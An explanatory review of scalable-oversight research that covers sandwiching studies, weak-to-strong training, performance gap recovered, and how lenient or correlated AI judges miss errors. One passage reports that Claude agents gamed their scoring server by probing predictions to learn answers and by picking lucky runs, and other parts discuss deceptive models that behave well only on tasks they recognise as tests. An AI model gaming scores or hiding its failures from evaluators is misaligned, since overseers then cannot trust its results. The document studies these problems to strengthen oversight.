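# Can weaker evaluators catch the failures of stronger AI systems? Sandwiching and weak-to-strong experiments compared with theoretical limits

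## What it means for a weaker evaluator to judge a stronger system

Developers train and approve AI systems largely by judging the systems' outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for turning a language model into an assistant, people rate the model's outputs, and training then makes outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. Before release, developers run the model on test prompts, and a person or a second model marks each response as acceptable or not. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy*, a paper mostly by researchers at Meta, that counts of this kind feed directly into release decisions.

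All of this works as long as the rater can tell good work from bad. The OpenAI study *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where it may stop working, in which a future assistant writes a million lines of very complicated code and its supervisors cannot reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives nearly the same example and adds that models already write vast amounts of code. If a rater approves a faulty answer during training, the answer gets through and the model also learns to give more like it.

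A *weak evaluator* is a person or model that judges the work of a *strong system*, a model that does the task better than the evaluator can. Weak and strong are relative to the task, so a physician may be a strong evaluator of medical advice and a weak evaluator of a compiler. An evaluator that is worse at a task may still be able to check the result. Few people could factor a ten-digit number by hand, but anyone with a calculator can multiply two proposed factors and see whether they give that number. Other work, such as a million lines of code, is much harder to check. It is an open question how much of the work people want from AI is easy to check.

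*Scalable oversight* means methods meant to keep supervision reliable when the supervised system is more capable than its supervisor. *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique* points out that researchers also use the term more narrowly, for methods that strengthen the overseer. Ansh uses this narrower sense in *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, distinguishing methods that strengthen the overseer, for instance by having a second copy of the model argue against the first, from methods that leave the overseer weak and try to make the strong model generalise correctly from flawed labels. Ansh regards these as two approaches to the same problem and thinks the same experiments can test both.

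### Two experimental designs

Someone has to know the right answer to tell whether a weak evaluator missed a failure, but in the situation that worries people, nobody does. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way around this using existing models. Researchers pick a task on which the model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, and the experts score the result. This is called *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

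In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the then untested proposal into a research programme and ran a first small experiment with non-experts and an unreliable AI assistant. They illustrate the design with an example from Cotra, in which a language model was trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, along with a great deal of outdated and false medical writing. People with no medical training must get the model to give only appropriate advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical text. They may question the model, compare its answers or retrain it. They stop when they are convinced that it performs well, so they have to recognise good answers as well as obtain them. Clinicians see the result only after that, and compare it with what their own careful supervision would have produced.

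Experts are expensive, so many experiments replace them with a test set that has known correct answers. The experimenters hide these answers, called the *ground truth*, from the evaluator and use them only for scoring. Researchers still use the design with harder tasks. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert is a user who wants a piece of software but can neither specify it fully nor check the result. Success is measured by how close the user's supervision comes to an expert's.

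The other design has no people in it. In *weak-to-strong training*, researchers train a strong model on labels that a weaker model produced and then test it against ground truth. Burns and colleagues set it up in three steps:

1. They fine-tune a small model on ground truth (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples). This model is the weak supervisor. Its predictions on fresh examples, mistakes included, become the weak labels.
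2. They fine-tune a large model on those weak labels. This is the student.
3. They fine-tune the same large model on ground truth instead. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do when the supervision is good.

The student could learn to copy its supervisor's mistakes. It may do better because a large model has usually picked up the relevant skill already, from the huge body of text in its initial training, so the labels need only indicate which skill the task calls for. The supervisor, a small model, never inspects the student's answers. The experiment measures whether the student reproduces the supervisor's errors, which is only indirect evidence of whether a weaker evaluator can catch a stronger system's failures.

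Small models are cheap and fast to run, and weak-to-strong experiments can use any pair of models and any task with known answers. But the experiments are less realistic, and Burns and colleagues name two ways they differ from humans supervising a superhuman model. A future model will probably have learned a great deal about how humans think and err, so it may imitate a human supervisor's mistakes more readily than today's large models imitate a small model's. Today's models have also read human solutions to the kinds of task in the tests, and an ability that no human has demonstrated in writing may be harder to draw out. Ansh adds that both weak-to-strong experiments and sandwiching need tasks with known answers, so a deceptive model that could recognise such tasks could behave well on them and badly elsewhere.

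### What the judge gets to see

Small models can also take the place of human judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, use weaker language models this way and vary the help that the judge receives. In their baseline, the judge answers the question without help. In *consultancy*, one model argues for one answer to the judge, with no opponent; in their version, the judge may ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in a consultancy.

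In *debate*, a second model argues against the first, or criticises its answer, before the judge decides. Debate is meant to expose flaws that the judge would otherwise miss. A *critic* is a model that gives a verdict on whether another model's answer is right, with reasons. That verdict can also be wrong, so the judge has to assess both the answer and the criticism.

Theorists worry most about the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a flaw that neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate. Suppose an argument has 200 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check ten. If the honest debater can name the false step, the judge needs to check only that one. But if the honest debater knows only that the conclusion is false, the judge has to pick steps at random and finds the flaw one time in twenty.

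### Measuring how much of a gap closes

Weak-to-strong experiments usually report the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), the share of the distance between the weak supervisor's score and the strong model's ceiling that the training closes. Burns and colleagues introduced it, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it out as a formula:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

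If a weak supervisor scores 60, a student trained on its labels scores 72, and the same student trained on ground truth would score 80, then the student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means weak labels worked as well as ground truth.

The PGR doesn't show how large the gap between supervisor and ceiling is. With a supervisor at 78, a student at 79 and a ceiling of 80, the PGR is 0.5, which looks close to the first result although the student gained only one point. A gap this small also makes the PGR sensitive to measurement error. An error of one point in the student's score moves it to 0 or 1, compared with a change of 0.05 in the first example. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which uses the measure in a different experiment,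 warns that values can become arbitrarily large when the floor and ceiling are nearly equal, and so averages the underlying scores before taking the ratio. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the Anthropic study, chose their two models partly because the gap between them was substantial.

A high PGR with one set of models and data also may not carry over to others. In that study, two researchers spent a week tuning known methods on a pair of small models and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on a much larger production model, it improved performance by half a point, which was within the noise.

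### Why accuracy is a poor measure of failure detection

PGR describes a student after training. For an evaluator that passes or rejects answers, two error rates are more useful than accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator passes as correct, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of correct answers that it marks as wrong. Accuracy can be high even for an evaluator that catches no wrong answers, when most answers are correct.

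Suppose a strong system gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. One judge accepts every answer, while another rejects 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones.

| | Accepts everything | Catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, of 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Correct answers rejected, of 950 | 0 | 47.5 |
| False acceptance rate | 100% | 40% |
| False rejection rate | 0% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 93.25% |

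The useless judge is more accurate, making 50 mistakes against the other judge's average of 67.5, because even a small false rejection rate adds many mistakes when 950 of the answers are correct. Yet the other judge cuts the share of wrong answers among those accepted from 5% to about 2.2%. Accuracy becomes more misleading as the strong system improves and its failures become rarer.

Collot and colleagues report a real case. On 1,000 items, of which 83 were violations, one judge was 90% accurate and caught 57% of the violations, while another was 85% accurate and caught 76%. They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad items caught and the share of good items accepted. In the table above that comes to 77.5% for the second judge and 50%, the level of a coin toss, for the one that accepts everything. They also show what a judge's errors do to a comparison between systems.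 If a fraction x of a system's answers is wrong, the judge flags on average

(share of wrong answers caught) × x + (false rejection rate) × (1 − x)

so a true difference between two systems shrinks by a factor equal to the first rate minus the second. For the second judge the factor is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, and it would report two systems with error rates of 5% and 15% as 5.5 points apart.

Model judges are often too lenient. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models judged feedback that the same models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge could miss most of it and still have high overall accuracy. A judge that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and caught 25% of the invalid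 feedback would be right 90.7% of the time, slightly less often than one that approved everything. The judges were not systematically weaker than the models they judged, so weakness alone does not explain their leniency.

Evaluators can also wrongly reject valid work. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that models write to check the work of AI agents, and for all 19 models the checkers were better at rejecting bad solutions than at accepting valid ones. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's checkers let through none of the attacks but accepted only 23% of the valid solutions. An evaluator can achieve a low false acceptance rate by rejecting nearly everything, so the two error rates need to be read together. The choice of cut-off can also make an evaluator seem worse at judging stronger models. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) tested 19 reward models, which give answers numerical scores,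 and found that wrong answers from stronger models passed a fixed cut-off more often. The effect disappeared after the researchers reset the cut-off so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed.

Asking several judges helps if they fail on different answers. In the study by Jain and colleagues, a majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, a third were accepted by six or more of eight model judges. A randomly chosen judge accepted a wrong answer about half the time, so if the judges' errors were independent, only about 15% of the answers would have been accepted by six or more. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a result that the votes of nine frontier judges are worth about two independent votes.

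The same dependence can exist between evaluator and system. Their errors are *correlated* when they make mistakes on the same items more often than chance would produce. Suppose the 1,000 answers were to yes-or-no questions, and the evaluator checks each one by answering the question itself, with 95% accuracy. If its mistakes are independent of the system's, it catches about 47 of the 50 wrong answers. If it errs on exactly the same 50 questions, it catches none, even though it is still 95% accurate.

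### Average performance and guarantees

The claim that a weak evaluator does well on average on a set of tasks is easily confused with the claim that no failure of a given kind can escape it. Experiments with ground truth measure average performance, and their results apply to the particular evaluator, system and questions tested. Limit theorems give conditions under which the second claim is false, because some failure gets past any evaluator with the stated restrictions.

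No number of good results can establish the second claim. An evaluator that caught all of 300 wrong answers drawn at random from some source could still miss up to about 1% of the wrong answers from that source, at 95% confidence. If the strong system later produces a different kind of wrong answer, for instance because training has favoured whatever the evaluator accepts, that figure no longer applies. A theorem that some failure must escape doesn't establish how often such failures occur, which could be almost never or every day. The judge that catches 30 of 50 wrong answers makes the accepted answers more reliable, but the other 20 still get past it.

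## Non-experts working with an unreliable AI assistant

### The first sandwiching experiment

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tested whether ordinary people could get better answers from a flawed model than it gives by default. The model was a 52-billion-parameter chatbot, weak by today's standards. They hired ten people through the data-labelling company Surge AI and assigned five to each of two sets of questions.

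The first set came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions taken largely from practice exams at high-school, university and professional level. Many need specialist knowledge that the model had partly learned in training and the participants mostly lacked. The second came from QuALITY, which tests how well people understand texts of about 5,000 words. Most educated adults could answer these questions after 15 to 30 minutes of reading, so the researchers allowed only five minutes to make the participants weak evaluators.

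Each participant answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. They could ask the model anything and clear the conversation when they suspected it was sticking to an earlier mistake, but they could not retrain it or look inside it. When working without the model, they could not use any outside help, including web search.

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
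| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted vote of four | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored much higher than either people or the model alone. But no experts took part. The expert figure for MMLU is a guess by the test's creators at what a committee of specialists would score, and the one for QuALITY comes from people who had no time limit.

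The results come from four people per task, because the researchers excluded one participant from each group. Those two had scored 84% and 89% on their own, better than the model, and sandwiching needs non-experts who do worse than the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which wouldn't be possible in real oversight. They seem to have learned little from this, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work. But it let them find out which ways of questioning the model worked, and they didn't have to judge for themselves when their method had become reliable.

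The participants were often sure of wrong answers. Their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, and 19% of those answers were wrong. Those were about 16 of the vote's 22 mistakes, so a developer who sent only the doubtful cases to an expert would have missed most of the errors.

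The assistant also agreed with participants too readily. This helped when they corrected its mistakes, but it also went along with their misunderstandings. Participants learned to trust it on single facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Many asked about each answer choice as a separate true-or-false question, and cleared the chat between questions, to see whether it contradicted itself.

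That check fails when the model is consistently wrong. One participant asked which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. The assistant said that the group with a democratic leader was the most productive and, in a fresh conversation, that authoritarian leadership had not produced the most. Both answers were wrong, and the participant chose the democratic style. Bowman and colleagues give this as an example of people accepting false claims that sound confident and plausible.

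### How much checking the participants did

A person and a model can do better together without the person catching any of the model's mistakes, if the person knows some things that the model doesn't. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reexamined the 2022 data and found signs of this. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. A second dataset from the same experimenters showed a larger difference, 3.6 against 5.8. If cross-examining the model had produced the improvement, one might expect longer conversations to end in correct answers more often. The researchers suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

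A rough calculation shows that participants could have roughly matched their assisted MMLU score by keeping the answers they were certain of and copying the model on the rest. Suppose a participant is certain of 43% of the answers and guesses at the others, with four choices each. That gives 57%, the score of people alone. If the participant copies the model instead of guessing, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, the score rises to between 75% and 76%, almost exactly what people with the model achieved.

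The message counts are weaker evidence than they look, because hard questions probably produce both longer conversations and more mistakes. There was no such pattern on QuALITY, and the same calculation gives 72%, about five points below the actual score. On QuALITY, participants could check the assistant by asking it for a quotation and then searching the text for it.

Recchia and colleagues studied what happens when people have little knowledge to contribute. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered alone and then chatted with GPT-3.5, using the questioning strategies that had seemed to work in 2022. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked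 directly beforehand.

Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after chatting with the model. The model alone scored 75%, so participants would have scored higher by always accepting its first answer, though they would then have caught none of its errors. Each of the 192 participants saw one question that the model first answered incorrectly, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer. They therefore missed about 62% of the model's errors. The overall score of 71% implies that they also got about 18% of the questions wrong where the model's first answer was right.

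Even the count of 72 catches overstates how much the participants detected. In 20 of them, the model gave the correct answer this time. In 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself or worked out the right answer by approaching the question from several angles. Recchia and colleagues doubt that these methods would work on a competent deceiver or on a model whose false beliefs are consistent with one another.

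### What trust in the model does to a verdict

The researchers had told all participants that the assistant was usually but not always right. This invites *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants moved towards the model's first answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. The average shift would take a person from even odds to about 82% confidence in a correct answer and about 69% in a wrong one.

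In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people much better conditions. They hired 106 freelancers, gave each of them 48 questions of the same kinds over several weeks, and asked for about 20 minutes of web research per question. Participants stated their confidence before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after the research. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly.

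After doing their research, participants became more confident in the model's answer, including when it was wrong. This happened even in a second wave of recruits, who earned an extra $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think participants may have counted support for any claim in the model's answer as support for its conclusion. For example, one question asked for the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, and both options began with the same words. Confirming that the model had translated those words correctly would not have helped participants choose between the options.

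The experiment can't show how much of this came from trust in the model, because every participant heard the same description of its reliability. A comparison group told that the model was usually wrong would have helped. Some questions may also have misled people whatever they believed about the model. Ten people who did the task with no AI answer scored 73%, about the same as the 74% of those who saw only GPT-4's answer. The two best of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, but with only ten people that could be due to who happened to sign up.

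The list of points to investigate didn't help. The group that received it scored 73%, and in the first wave it did slightly worse than the other group. Experts judged only about 40% of the points likely to send a non-expert in a useful direction. The chance of a bonus also had no detectable effect in the first experiment.

Giving participants an argument for each of the two answers before the chat showed some promise. In the first experiment, the half who read these arguments were not significantly more accurate overall (73% against 69%), but they moved less towards the model's answer and were right more often when it was wrong. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, so it needs repeating. The result fits what Kenton and colleagues found with weak models as judges, which also did better with arguments on both sides when the stronger model was wrong.

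### Showing the evidence and leaving out the verdict

If seeing the model's answer biases the search for evidence, an assistant might help more by providing evidence without its opinion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The assistant was another model, which searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed.

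The assistant was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, and the average rater on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the assistant raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

The researchers then split raters from the same pool into ten groups, each of which saw a different part of the assistant's output or none of it. On the 280 uncertain sentences, only showing the search results and quotations, with no reasoning or verdict, improved accuracy significantly. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, raters who saw this evidence scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0% compared with 61.5%, a difference that could easily be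 chance.

Raters who saw all of the assistant's output, including its reasoning, verdict and confidence, scored 84% when the assistant was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help. Showing raters two full arguments for opposite verdicts removed both the harm and the benefit, possibly because the text was so long that they ignored it.

This partly explains why 20 minutes of research helped so little in the confirmation bias study, where participants had read the model's conclusion before they started. The tasks and people differ too much to compare the two studies directly, but in both, people had trouble setting aside a wrong verdict once they had seen it.

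The fact-checking result is less encouraging for a weak evaluator than it first appears. People were more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences, so they were the stronger party there. When raters judged every sentence, the assistant's help made them more accurate, but not more accurate than the assistant alone. The gain came from choosing which sentences people should judge, and that depended on a model whose confidence fell when it was likely to be wrong. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which may slightly overstate it.

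In a later round, raters from the same pool had become more practised, and unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing evidence no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and showing the full output with verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than having no help.

### Finding the error as well as rejecting the answer

In all these experiments the evaluator only had to pick an answer or a label, and could score a point by rejecting a flawed solution for a bad reason or by luck. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides a collection of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban that allows a stricter test. An evaluator must first decide whether a solution is flawed and then say what is wrong with it. Experts confirmed which solutions were correct and, for most of the flawed ones,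 marked or described the error.

The evaluators here were language models, with human experts only as a comparison, so the results don't show how well non-experts would do. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at finding the first error.

The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict about a computer program for the wrong reason. The best model identified the problem in 40% of them and human experts in 26%. These figures are uncertain because experts often disagreed about these cases and a Claude model decided whether two descriptions of an error matched. Scoring only the verdicts would have counted all of these arguments as successes. An evaluator who relies on such arguments could be right for now but have no way of noticing when the same bad reasoning leads to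 a wrong conclusion.

### When no expert is left above the model

The medical part of the same collection also shows a difficulty with sandwiching itself, because a single clinician was worse than the best model at telling correct solutions from flawed ones. This part contains 222 solutions, 160 of them flawed, to questions selected to be hard for models. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and here rewards accepting correct solutions without also accepting flawed ones. The best model scored 0.94 and the clinician 0.55. Accepting every solution would have scored 0.44. The clinician named the error in 34% of the flawed solutions and the best model in 80%.

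Medicine may still have experts who can mark the model's work, despite the clinician's low score. Several clinicians had produced the reference answers together, and Recchia and colleagues point out that a panel might have done better than one person. But researchers may now need a panel to score experiments that one doctor could once score alone, and a panel can also lose its advantage over the model.

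Once the model is better than the expert, the scores can become badly misleading. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the model is right 95% of the time and the expert 90%, and that their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 14% of the questions, and the expert is wrong in 68% of those disagreements. A perfect evaluator, who accepts every correct answer from the model and rejects every wrong one, would therefore seem to pass 68% of the model's errors when measured against the expert's answers.

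An answer key that is better than any single expert avoids this problem, but a strong enough model makes few errors for an evaluator to catch. A model that scores 98% on a 50-problem test gives only one wrong answer to test an evaluator on. The test questions also need checking. Recchia and colleagues used 222 medical solutions from a set of 319, leaving out the other 97 because experts had not confirmed that the question and its answer choices were unambiguous.

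Jain and colleagues expect expert reference labels to become harder to collect as models improve, and note that there may already be no good way to get them for some subjects, such as moral reasoning. Researchers can keep using this design for a while by handicapping the participants, as the five-minute limit did in 2022, or by testing older models. They can also plant errors in correct solutions, as in several parts of *FindTheFlaws*, so that they know the answer without anyone having to outperform the model. But Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors may not resemble those that a deceptive model, or one trained to win arguments, would make.

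## Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong training avoids the shortage of experts by using a small model instead of people to label the training data for a larger model, called the student.

### The OpenAI experiments of 2023

Burns and colleagues introduced the design with a series of models built like GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time. The largest used about ten million times as much computation in its initial training as the smallest.

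The experiments covered three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language tests, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, all rewritten as questions with two possible answers. The second was finding the best move in chess puzzles. The third was reward modelling, the step in reinforcement learning from human feedback in which a model learns to predict which of several responses people will prefer. This task used human comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT.

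| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tests | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the gap is small | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little change |

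The students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing. But they recovered the least performance in reward modelling, which is also the task closest to how developers train assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

Since small gaps worked better in chess, the researchers tried crossing a large gap in several steps. They trained a slightly larger model on the smallest model's labels, then used that model's labels to train the next, and so on up to the largest. This raised the PGR in chess but helped only slightly on the language tests and not at all in reward modelling.

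Changing the training objective had a much larger effect on the language tests. Ordinary training penalises the student whenever it departs from the weak label. The researchers added a *confidence loss*, a second term that strengthens the student's own prediction even when the label contradicts it. Suppose the label is "yes" and the student gives "no" a probability of 80%. The label pushes the student towards "yes" while the new term pushes it further towards "no", so the student can keep a confident prediction when the label is wrong. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

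The confidence loss doesn't use ground truth, so it can help only if the student's confident predictions are right more often than the labels they override. The loss made results slightly worse for smaller students. The researchers also checked their methods against ground truth many times during development, which a real supervisor couldn't do, although they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tests out of that process.

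For reward modelling, they instead began by training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which responses people had preferred. This raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2, but most of the gap remained.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

Burns and colleagues found evidence that the largest students already had much of the skill they needed. On many of the language tests, these models did about as well with five worked examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning on correct answers.

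The kind of mistakes in the labels also matters. Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 film reviews as positive or negative and gets 200 wrong. Of these mistakes, 100 follow no pattern the student can learn. The other 100 are on sarcastic reviews, which the teacher always takes for praise. A student that learns the general rule will not copy the first 100 mistakes, but it may also learn to count sarcastic praise as positive. It would then be 90% accurate, compared with the teacher's 80%. If training on correct answers would have given 95%, the PGR is 0.67.

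A student can learn even scattered mistakes if it fits the labels closely enough. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the gap between the two models was large. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.15 on the language tests and 0.05 in reward modelling, but finding that moment requires correct answers.

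The students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have shared some of the teachers' mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of these mistakes. The confidence loss further reduced the students' agreement with their teachers, mainly on questions the teachers had got wrong.

A model can contain better information than its answers show. The researchers used correct labels to train a linear classifier on the student's internal activity, and it reached 72% accuracy on average. After the student was fine-tuned on weak labels, a new classifier of the same kind reached 78%, which was also noticeably better than the answers of students trained on weak labels in the ordinary way. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the right answers easier to extract from the student's internal activity, though training the classifier still required correct labels.

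These mechanisms may work less well with human teachers, whose mistakes may be easier for a future model to copy. Burns and colleagues did test their other concern, that the students had already read human solutions to similar tasks. They took a model that had learned from images without any labels and trained it on labels from AlexNet, an old image classifier. The student still did much better than AlexNet. That is some evidence that weak labels can draw out skills the student never saw demonstrated, but classifying images is very different from judging complicated code.

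### What disagreement with the teacher reveals

In a simple mathematical setting, the student's improvement exactly equals its disagreement with the teacher. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) credits this result to Charikar and colleagues (2024) and extends it to several teachers.

Let *f* be the correct answers and *g* = *f* + *e* the teacher's labels, where *e* is the teacher's error. The student can express only a limited family of functions, and training selects the member of that family closest to *g*. Split the error into a part *a* that the student can express and a part *b* that it can't. Li and Cai measure error as the average squared difference, and with that measure the sizes of the two parts add up. If the student can express *f* exactly, it learns *f* + *a*, and therefore:

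- teacher's error = |*a*|² + |*b*|²
- student's error = |*a*|²
- improvement = |*b*|² = average squared difference between student and teacher

The part of the error that the student can't express disappears, and the rest passes to the student in full.

Under this result, the student's disagreement with the teacher indicates how much the student has improved only if the student can express the correct answers. Li and Cai construct two cases in which it can't. Both cases have the same teacher labels, the same trained student and the same disagreement between them, but the correct answers differ. In one case the student's error is 3 units lower than the teacher's, and in the other it is 1 unit higher. Someone who sees only the labels and the student cannot tell which case they are in, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

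The same mathematics shows why the more accurate teacher may be the worse choice. Suppose teacher A has an error of 4, all of it in patterns the student can express, and teacher B has an error of 9, of which only 1 is in such patterns. If the student can express the correct answers, its error is 4 after learning from A and 1 after learning from B.

In Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy is a poor guide to that value in practice. Their exact results assume a linear student and squared error, neither of which applies to ordinary fine-tuning of a language model.

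### Claude agents search for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic reported on an attempt to automate the search for weak-to-strong methods. Nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel and shared results on a forum. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student was one with 4 billion, and the task was to predict which chat responses people preferred. The agents could send predictions to a server, which returned the PGR. They reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days at a cost of about $18,000, compared with the human researchers' 0.23.

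Several of the agents' methods used information already in the student model to judge which labels were reliable. Wen and colleagues report that one method reached a PGR of 0.75 by keeping only half of the training examples, favouring those whose labels matched how the student's internal representation grouped similar examples. Another estimated how likely each label was to be wrong, based on the teacher's confidence and the untrained student's preferences, and replaced the label with a corrected probability. It reached a PGR of 0.78.

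The researchers also tested two of the methods on judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in coding. It relied heavily on the untrained student's own judgements, which were much poorer in coding.

The label-correcting method gave no significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4, the production model. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method in its announcement, but Wen and colleagues report its PGR on the small models as 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 was apparently never tested at production scale. They think the correction failed because the model's initial preferences on the production data were too weak to be useful, and suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences might have helped.

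The agents also tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Agents also changed single predictions to learn the correct answers from the change in PGR, or trained with many random starting points and kept the result that happened to score best.

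Anthropic found and disqualified such entries, and says they don't invalidate the results. But none of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and limiting the number of submissions didn't prevent them at any practical limit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring effectively let the agents tune on the test set, so some of the 0.97 probably reflects a good fit to that particular test. The search also depended on a score computed from correct answers, which a supervisor wouldn't have for work that nobody can check.

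### Filtering the teacher's labels

Throwing out doubtful labels can help a great deal if the filter is good. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to predict whether each of the teacher's answers is correct, using the teacher's internal state at the last word of each answer. The network learns from one dataset with known answers and then scores the teacher's labels on another. The student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

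The table below gives the students' average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. Each column that involves training uses the same number of examples.

| | Teacher | Untrained student | Randomly chosen weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1B teaching 13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B teaching 14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

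In five of eight pairings on these tests, filtered weak labels did about as well as correct ones. They did significantly better in one pairing and worse in two. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that, for the large OLMo2 student, training on random weak labels achieved 12% of the gain over the untrained student that correct labels would give, while training on filtered ones achieved 96%.

PGR would make the difference look much smaller because it measures improvement from the teacher's accuracy. The large OLMo2 student already has a PGR of 0.81 before any training. Training on random weak labels raises it to 0.83, and training on filtered ones raises it to 0.99. A high PGR may therefore mostly reflect what the student could do without any supervision, so the untrained student's score is useful for interpreting any reported PGR.

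In chess, some of the Qwen3 students trained on filtered labels did better than those trained on correct answers. The 14-billion-parameter student solved 44.1% of puzzles with filtered labels and 39.9% with correct answers. Its teacher solved only 6.9%. Most of this advantage came from the choice of puzzles. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles but used the dataset's answers for all of them, the student solved 43.6%. The largest OLMo2 student did worse with filtered labels, solving 41.5% of puzzles compared with 54.5% with correct answers.

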